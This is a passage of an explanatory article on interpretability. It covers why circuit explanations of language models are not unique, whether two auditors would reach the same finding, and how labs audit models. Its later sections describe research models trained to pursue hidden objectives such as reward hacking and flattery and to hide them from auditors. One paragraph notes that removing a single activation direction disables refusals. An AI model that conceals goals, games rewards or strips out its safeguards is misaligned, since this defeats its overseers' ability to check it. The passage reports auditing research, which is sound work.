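| X is 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X is 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X is 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. The first two changes would be misleading by themselves, since ablating either part has no effect. The other two patch in a value from another input and show that each part can control the output.

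Some circuits that fit the behaviour equally well under one type of ablation no longer do so under a stricter one. If the researcher replaces B with its value from another input instead of 0, circuit {A} gives the wrong answer whenever X is 0 and the substituted value is 1.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data can single out one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the term to explanations of neural networks and describes two ways they can fail to be identifiable. One is underspecification, where many explanations fit because there is too little evidence to choose between them. The other is overdetermination, where the network really has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, as A and B are. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more targeted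 interventions, such as the four above.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for different circuits that fit the same behaviour in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

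They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network where it might be running. They tried two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. Both got perfect scores on interchange interventions, and together they had 159 ways to match their variables to neurons.

The count of 85 somewhat overstates the problem. The researchers did not require circuits to be minimal, so the count includes the whole network and any working circuit with unneeded components added. They also ran each circuit in isolation, a test that {A} and {B} both pass. The 159 matches are more worrying because they still held when the researchers intervened on the network's internal activations.

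The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Even the larger figures are undercounts, because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. A bigger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

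When the researchers trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations instead fell as they added gates, up to about four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so these counts are a poor guide to how many explanations a language model would have.

### Language-model circuits with few edges in common

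Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, but a search can look for a second circuit that avoids the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used a search that learns which edges to keep, and added a penalty for reusing edges:

loss = task error + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap

The overlap term counts the edges that earlier circuits used, each weighted by how likely the search is to keep it. The λs set how much each term matters.

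Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. They describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On several grammar tasks and a Python task, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11%.

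Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use. Their removal tests don't fit this conclusion well. If the circuits were independent routes like A and B, removing the first should leave the second working. But when they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about chance, although it still contained 93% of the second circuit's edges. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are essential, or other edges interfere when the first circuit is gone.

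The shared edges may well account for most of the circuits' performance. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which had about 930 edges each, yet those 11 alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. Three edges were enough for 86.7%. They form a chain from the initial token vectors to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

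In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the score of the right answer. It probably succeeds here because the search has cut its query and key inputs, so its attention is spread evenly. It lowers a name's score each time the name appears, so the name that appears twice drops further. If so, this tiny circuit reaches the right answer by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

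Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, well below chance. This is puzzling if the edges form a single chain, because removing one edge should then do as much damage as removing two.

When the researchers barred the search from using the three edges, it found no circuit that reached 80% on the whole task. The search succeeded only after they split the sentences by the order of the names. Within each group, the answer is always the first name mentioned or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated. The circuits that avoid the three edges may therefore be solving an easier problem.

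Some of the variety also comes from loose search criteria. When another method, Edge Pruning, searched for IOI circuits that only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%.

Chen and colleagues back up their experiments with a theorem. It treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. There are so many possible sums that two of them must nearly coincide, much as two people in a group of 367 must share a birthday. For circuits of s edges out of E, this is guaranteed when

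(number of ways to choose s edges from E) > (2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ

where B is the largest contribution of any edge, δ is how close the two sums must be, and D is the number of logits to match over all the prompts. The right-hand side grows very fast with D. The proof counts each head and each MLP as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most about 10⁴⁶ circuits of any one size. If each logit could take 100 distinguishable values, the guarantee would run out after 22 logits.

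The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The theorem assumes that they agree with the full model. It makes non-unique circuits plausible, but the experiments are better evidence for them.

### An exact count of attention heads

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, came closer to the complete searches possible in toy networks. They examined GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. In each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effect on the IOI task and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differed in which name was repeated, so they had opposite answers. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from the other prompt, and counted the swap as a success if the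 model then preferred the other prompt's answer.

In every model, exactly one set of the smallest possible size succeeded more than 90% of the time. In GPT-2 small, that set was heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, three of the four S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. In each of the other five models, it was one of the 10,296 possible pairs, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10.

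This test can distinguish {A, B} from {A} and {B}. In the toy network, swapping A alone changes the output when X is 0 but not when X is 1, so it succeeds half the time, and the same is true of B. Only swapping both succeeds every time, so {A, B} is the unique smallest set at a threshold of 90%.

The result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because the test counted heads instead of edges, left the rest of the model running, and considered only the smallest successful set. The number of heads needed also depends on the threshold for success. The best set of three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded 90.5% of the time, so it only just qualified. At a threshold of 95%, GPT-2 small needed four of the 14 heads, and two of the other models needed three instead of two. All six models chose the right name 98.9–99.8% of the time, so their accuracy didn't reflect these differences.

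### Which neurons in a group are necessary

Researchers often support a claim about neurons by changing a whole group of them at once. For example, Cammarata's essay reported that removing 18 neurons made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King*. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured how much of such a group is necessary. It tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 MLP neurons, changing activations only at the last token of the prompt.

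The first experiment gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing the same group reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help to answer questions about capitals.

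But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the lead barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so swapping them made little difference. The model depends on this roughly constant signal, but there is no evidence that it carries information about Paris or Stockholm. A comparison with random neurons couldn't have revealed this, since random neurons had no effect either way.

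The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" Yavuz took the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was the intermediate step (here, France) and copied them into the full question. An answer counted as flipped if the intermediate step then got a higher logit than the right answer:

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped an answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each worked |
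|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Unlike the neurons in the first experiment, the selected groups affected their own question much more than other questions. Still, copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85–92% of the right answer's lead, so much of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying the intermediate one.

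The non-overlapping subsets could result from simple addition rather than separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.75 logits. If the lead is 4, any six neurons lower it by 4.5, so either half of the group can flip the answer. If the model is more confident and the lead is 6, the same mechanism takes nine neurons to flip the answer, and any two sets of nine out of 12 overlap.

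The data fit this explanation fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, though a subset's combined effect was generally somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the lead was below 4 logits, but only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming on new questions. He also identified the non-overlapping subsets from logits and did not check what the model would write.

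### Redundancy or noise

Two searches may return different circuits because the model has two ways of producing the behaviour, or because the search is unstable. More data can reduce instability, but no amount of data will distinguish {A} from {B} if the researcher only tests circuits in isolation with zero ablation.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, separated these causes by repeating the search. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Given A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, the model should predict D. The researchers drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the models' training data, plus a mixed control set. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models, with a fresh sample of tokens each time. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

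They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either:

| Model | Average overlap, same condition | Average overlap, different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4B, repeating the search within one word-frequency band gives circuits with an overlap of only 0.39. Circuits from different bands have an average overlap of 0.37, so nearly all the difference between them appears even when word frequency stays the same. A researcher who ran the search only once per band would miss this and might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

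The repeats also show that edges are more trustworthy when they are found in all five conditions. Across the five models, 57–82% of these edges turned up in every repeat, compared with 1–2% of the edges found in only one condition.

Arbitrary choices within a search can also change the circuit it finds. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tests the heads within each layer, the resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges but all shared only 174. EAP returned different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the sentences. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a variance study which found that gradient-based scores like EAP's vary widely between inputs.

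Rewording a prompt does not always add noise. When Yavuz reworded the question but kept each group of neurons fixed, the ranking of the 4,095 non-empty subsets by effect barely changed (correlations of 0.97–0.98). By contrast, in another study that Bayat Makou and colleagues cite, the circuits for individual IOI prompts grouped by sentence template. If differences between templates persist when the search is repeated, they may reflect real differences in how the model works.

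Even with a fixed list of candidate circuits, choosing the best one on a small sample leads to errors. He and colleagues tested cases where the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of a threshold, so any claim that a set would pass was false. Judging every candidate on the same 100 prompts led to a false claim 38% of the time, and using 2,000 prompts reduced this to 16%. A sequential test that allowed for the number of candidates made no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits.

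### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Chen and colleagues interpret low overlap as a sign of competing mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues think the circuits they found perform the same computation with different edges. Both groups, which include Jingcheng Niu, agree that a single search doesn't find *the* circuit for a task.

The case for one mechanism rests mainly on transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all conditions, added the edges found in only one, and measured

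transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other conditions) / (gain in accuracy on its own condition)

The added edges' benefit for common words ranged from 81% of their benefit for rare words in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. If the edges did something special for rare words, these percentages should be much lower. The researchers also swapped internal activations between the word-frequency bands and found them interchangeable.

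Results for a shared core were less clear. Edges found in most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in all five conditions recovered much less, from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. So the circuits share a core only if it can include edges that some of them lack.

These tests can detect a real difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablation confirmed that copying and recall used different parts of the network in six of the models, and the tests found the difference in all six.

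Many studies use a coarser test that would have hidden the differences between the copying circuits. It keeps all the outgoing edges of every part in the circuit, instead of only the edges the search selected. This test raised the copying circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit missing important edges could still look complete.

For copying, the evidence favours one mechanism. But word frequency was unlikely to change how a model copies, and the researchers treated each edge as the same at every token position, so they could have missed finer differences. For IOI, the 11 shared edges suggest that Chen and colleagues' circuits also have something in common. But nobody has shown that these edges work the same way in the intact model, and the likely explanation for the three-edge circuit suggests they may not.

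Models with the same behaviour can have different circuits. He et al. found that recalling a country's capital required changing two heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B but three in the 0.5B and 3B versions, at a threshold of 90%. A circuit from one model may therefore be a poor guide to its successor, even if both pass the same behavioural tests.

### Reporting a set of circuits

Whether a circuit needs to be unique depends on how the analyst will use it. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful without being the only valid one if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets someone control it. Circuit {A} predicts the toy network's output perfectly as long as nobody interferes with the network, but an auditor who disables A to stop the behaviour will find that it continues.

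An analyst should therefore report every circuit found, with its score on the same held-out prompts. The analyst should also repeat the search with fresh prompts and different seeds, and penalise overlap with earlier circuits in at least one run. Listing how often each edge appears shows which edges are stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping only the edges selected in most repeats raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Testing each circuit on the conditions used to find the others helps to show whether the circuits are interchangeable. For a group of neurons, Yavuz recommends also reporting the sizes of the subsets that work, the model's original lead, and the effect of swapping in activations from other questions.

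The evidence a claim requires also depends on its wording. One example is enough to show that some set of at most three heads is sufficient, and that claim stays true however many other circuits exist. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller set. In tests on seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed 672 to 2,560 interventions to rule out every single head at the 90% threshold, and 110,000 to 330,000 to rule out every pair in the models where they tried it. Ruling out every alternative circuit of any size would take far more.

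They applied the same approach to refusals of harmful requests. In five models that normally refused 65–91% of such requests, removing one direction from the residual stream cut refusals to 1.4% or less. Between 120 and 200 test requests were enough to establish that the model would refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests with some direction removed. An auditor needs only one such direction to show that somebody could disable a safeguard this way. Showing that a harmful behaviour is gone is much harder, because the model may have another way to produce it.

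## Whether two auditors would reach the same finding

An audit is for people who can't repeat the work themselves, such as regulators and customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as rigorous verification of its safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check of a system to continuous verification that should withstand deception.

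If an audit is to rely on a circuit, another competent analyst should reach the same finding. The finding should also cover the inputs that matter and still hold after the developer updates the model.

Good records are necessary for two auditors to reach the same finding, but they don't guarantee it. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, a US standard for financial audits, requires records that let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. A second analyst could use such records to understand every step of a circuit search, and still find a different circuit by making other reasonable choices.

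### A behaviour that one prompt in a million triggers

Before anyone can explain a behaviour, someone has to see it. If a fraction p of prompts triggers it, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs on average once in 1,000,000 prompts, a test needs about 3 million prompts to have a 95% chance of triggering it. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance. If none of the 1,000 prompts produces a failure, the analyst can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day for a service that answers a million prompts a day.

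Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 1,000 times.

An analyst can build an attribution graph from one example, but most circuit searches average over many prompts. Collecting 100 natural examples of this behaviour would take about 100 million random prompts. The analyst could write variations on the first example instead, but the resulting circuit might explain only those variations.

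Researchers can use fewer samples when the rare event is a bad answer to a known prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

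To estimate such probabilities with less sampling, they steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers by adding a vector to its residual stream. They then correct for the steering:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × (probability of x in the original) / (probability of x in the steered copy)

Here x is an answer from the steered copy, and h(x) is 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated risk is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples, the analyst would see about 50 harmful answers from the copy but an average of only 0.05 from the original. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples. However, it works well only if the copy goes wrong in the same ways as the original.

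To account for rare prompts, Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It could also miss a behaviour that only one exact phrase triggers, because ordinary prompts might give no sign of it.

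### After the model changes

Developers update their models often, and a circuit found in one version may change in the next. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and searched for the circuit before and after. The original circuit had 297 attention heads. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, the new circuit contained 52% of them. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the circuit contained 68% of the original heads.

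The 52% is close to what chance would give. The fine-tuned model's circuit has about 265 heads, or 46% of the model's heads, and a random set of that size would contain about 46% of the original circuit. For the reinforcement-learning model, chance would give about 51%, so its 68% is better evidence that part of the circuit survived. Faithfulness was above 1 for the circuits in all three models, so an auditor who looked only at that score would not have noticed the change.

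Whether a finding still holds for a new version of a model also depends on how precise the finding is. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), fine-tuning on mathematical tasks changed a circuit's edges at two to three times the rate of its nodes. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) finds that base models and their instruction-tuned versions share about 64–66% of their top-ranked edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study that followed Pythia models through training and found that individual parts changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A claim about the algorithm may therefore remain true for longer than a list of edges, but an auditor would have to test the new version to confirm it.

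### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education, to prepare technical documentation. Under *Annex IV* of the Act, this documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the "technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs". Providers must also identify the system's version and describe relevant changes over its lifetime.

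Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people affected by certain decisions based on these systems have a separate right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" from the organisation that used it.

Neither provision mentions circuits. A provider might meet the requirement for "general logic" by describing the system's design, without explaining how the trained network reaches an answer. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) add in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that guidance on the Act acknowledges that the Act doesn't make clear how much transparency it requires.

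There is still time to settle this. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Providers who follow those standards will be presumed to comply.

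### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) tested whether analysts studying the same model with the same software would file compatible statements under Annex IV. The model was GPT-2 small and the behaviour was IOI. Mahale took every setting from a published implementation and, before the main run, registered the plan and draft abstracts for both possible outcomes.

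Each analysis, which Mahale calls a specification, combines seven settings. Two of the seven kinds of ablation don't use altered prompts, and the other five can each use four kinds, which makes 22 combinations. With seven search objectives, two prompt versions, five random seeds, four metrics and three thresholds, the total is

7 × 22 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 18,480

One search objective always crashed because of a bug in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned the circuits from the other 7,561 into statements about whether the behaviour lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it involves few parts, a moderate number or many.

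The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements:

F = 1 − (sum over statements of n(n − 1)) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that gave a particular statement, and N is 7,561. The flip rate was 73.2%, compared with about 89% if all nine possible statements had been equally common.

The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in early layers and many parts, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers and few parts. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of the edges that appeared in either.

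Making everyone use the same option for any one setting helped only a little:

| Setting that everyone shares | Options that ran | Flip rate that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for scoring the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Kind of altered prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt version | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

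### How much of the disagreement is about size

Much of the disagreement arose because the circuits ranged in size from 10 edges to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. When the statement also omitted size and named only early, middle or late layers, the rate was 27.1%.

Circuit size also helps to explain why the two leading statements contradict each other. All 2,692 specifications that produced circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same statement, and the counts imply that it was the early-layer one. These specifications account for most of that statement's share. The late-layer statement describes small circuits. A circuit with nearly a third of the model's edges and a circuit with ten edges are hardly rival accounts of the same mechanism.

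The 4% overlap is misleading for the same reason. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.1%, and about 18% of all pairs combined those two sizes.

The 27% figure, however, understates how often small circuits disagreed, because it includes the very large circuits, which never disagreed with others of their size. Mahale's figures imply that among circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, the ones a person might be able to read, pairs of equal size disagreed about 45% of the time.

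The circuits the searches found carried some information, since they disagreed less often than random circuits of equal size (27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3%).

Work by Bayat Makou and colleagues suggests that circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Mahale therefore checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but this was barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so they were not interchangeable.

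This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it looks. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, so many of their answers may have been close to guesses. A third of the specifications produced 10-edge circuits, which an auditor would probably reject before interpreting them. But the result doesn't depend only on these circuits, since kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where circuits were right 95% of the time.

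The 73.2% figure is also not an estimate of how often two real auditors would disagree. It gives every combination equal weight, but real analysts would tend to use common defaults, and some hypotheses require a particular kind of ablation. Discarding runs also skewed the mix of metrics. The metric that measures the damage from removing a circuit lost almost no specifications, while another lost 78%, so the former made up 52% of the final set instead of 25%.

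Mahale also wrote the program that turns circuits into statements. Other ways of dividing circuits by size gave flip rates of 70–77%, and leaving size out of the statement gave 57.3%. All these figures come from one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, but that model is also small and the task is the same.

### Agreement under a shared protocol

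Analysts who fix every setting in advance can get much closer agreement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for circuits in four models of up to 4 billion parameters, with three different samples of prompts in each. The circuits from different samples overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. This fits Mahale's finding that the random seed, which determined the prompts, made almost no difference to the flip rate.

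*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports less reassuring results from three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. It used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset from the original and can repeat prompts. Even with the other settings fixed, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56, and the Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 ones.

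Some of those circuits were so small that a single differing edge lowered their overlap considerably. Two 10-edge circuits that share nine edges, for example, have an overlap of 0.82. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits from various settings had only 3–12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap between such poor circuits is weak evidence of how stable a good one would be.

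Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Better search methods may make this standard easier to meet. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a search method whose circuits are about as faithful as those from EAP-IG but vary less when the prompts change.

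Shared software would remove another source of disagreement. *CircuitKIT* (2026) points out that researchers publish their methods in separate code repositories, each with its own type of ablation, and that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. A common toolkit makes comparisons easier, but analysts who all use the same flawed setting will agree on a wrong answer.

### A rule for filing

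Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement based on a circuit only if enough reasonable analyses support it. The provider lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs all the combinations and finds the share that gave the most common statement. The statement passes if

share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

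where α is the tolerance. Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance, so the share had to reach 95%, 90% or 80%. The IOI statement's 41.1% fails them all. The simplest version for an affected person had only two possible statements, and the more common one still reached just 72.9%.

A regulator could apply the rule without deciding which setting is correct. The computation may also become less of an obstacle. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) finds that AI analysts given the same data reach conclusions as varied as those of human teams, at a fraction of the cost. This makes it practical to map the range of defensible results.

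The loosest tolerance still allows a lot of disagreement. If 80% of analyses produce the same statement, two chosen at random will differ 32–36% of the time. If 95% do, two will differ nearly 10% of the time.

A provider could also pass by listing few settings or by making the statement vague. A program that always reported "the answer depends on several layers" would score 100%. More seriously, agreement doesn't show that a statement is true. In Mahale's comparison, random circuits of 1,000 edges or more all produced the same statement, so they would pass at any tolerance. The rule would be more useful if it also required the real circuits to do better than random ones of the same size.

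### Reviewing findings after publication

Someone also has to decide which settings are defensible, and that judgement may change as researchers find new problems. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called for continuous review of interpretability findings to supplement peer review. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that disagreed about how small networks learn a kind of abstract multiplication. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare.

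Lan and colleagues want an online platform for replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit in a paper. One of their examples is a forum comment from a researcher who retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. Such results are easy to miss. The platform would also track which claims depend on which evidence and warn readers if an assumption turned out to be false. Over time, researchers would turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors.

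They illustrate such an audit with an imaginary study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors check the prompts, repeat part of the experiment with new seeds and get similar results. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". If patching a component raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.4 but raises the probability of "non-urgent" by the same amount, the component looks important even though it doesn't favour either label. When the auditors use the logit difference instead, several supposedly important components have little or negative effect, and they reject the study's main claim.

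In this example, repeating the experiment confirmed the numbers but not the conclusion. Someone had to question the metric to find the error. In Mahale's study, the choice of metric also affected the flip rate more than any other setting did.

Lan and colleagues expect some researchers to object that the field is too young and changes too fast for standards. They reply that basic techniques such as activation patching are likely to last, and that guidelines can start with minimum requirements and change as evidence accumulates. Recruiting reviewers may be harder, since reviewing brings little career reward. Lan and colleagues hope that public records of reviewers' contributions will help, but acknowledge that the platform doesn't yet have the active users it needs.

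## What laboratories use when they audit a model

AI developers audit their own models before release, and some have begun to let outside researchers take part. An audit may need to explain something the model did, find a fault that nobody has noticed, or show that a particular danger is absent. Circuits are best suited to explaining what a model did, because most circuit searches start from prompts that already produce the behaviour. In the audits and auditing tests published so far, researchers have mostly used simpler methods. They read a model's active features, or they steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations.

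### A planted objective

In March 2025 Anthropic tested auditing methods on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a particular objective and then to keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways the developer did not intend. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of them found it.

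Four attempts are too few to measure how much each tool helps, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could attempt it many times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

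Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning the auditing exercise. The interpretability method that helped was probably feature reading, since Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. In one run, Anthropic's agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in the model's behaviour. Anthropic warns that it developed the agent on the same exercise it used for testing, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

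Auditors can sometimes identify a planted objective directly from a model's features. For *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers added small sets of extra weights to a Mistral model and a Qwen model. One set made the model promote a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse, another made it defend Ptolemy's epicycles, and a third made it slip praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster into its responses. The researchers then ranked features by how much more active they were on transcripts showing the objective than on control transcripts. Top features for the dessert objective responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes", and suppressing the planted objectives' features removed the behaviour completely.

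This is good evidence that the features matter, but to rank them, the researchers needed transcripts in which the model was already promoting the dessert. Anyone who read those transcripts could have spotted the objective without looking inside the model.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

AuditBench, released in February 2026, allows a fairer comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the answers. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from fictional documents describing it. One model in each pair then learned not to confess by imitating evasive answers, while the other had stronger training that also penalised confessions.

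An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model it was investigating. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
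| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Starting the answer with chosen words, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
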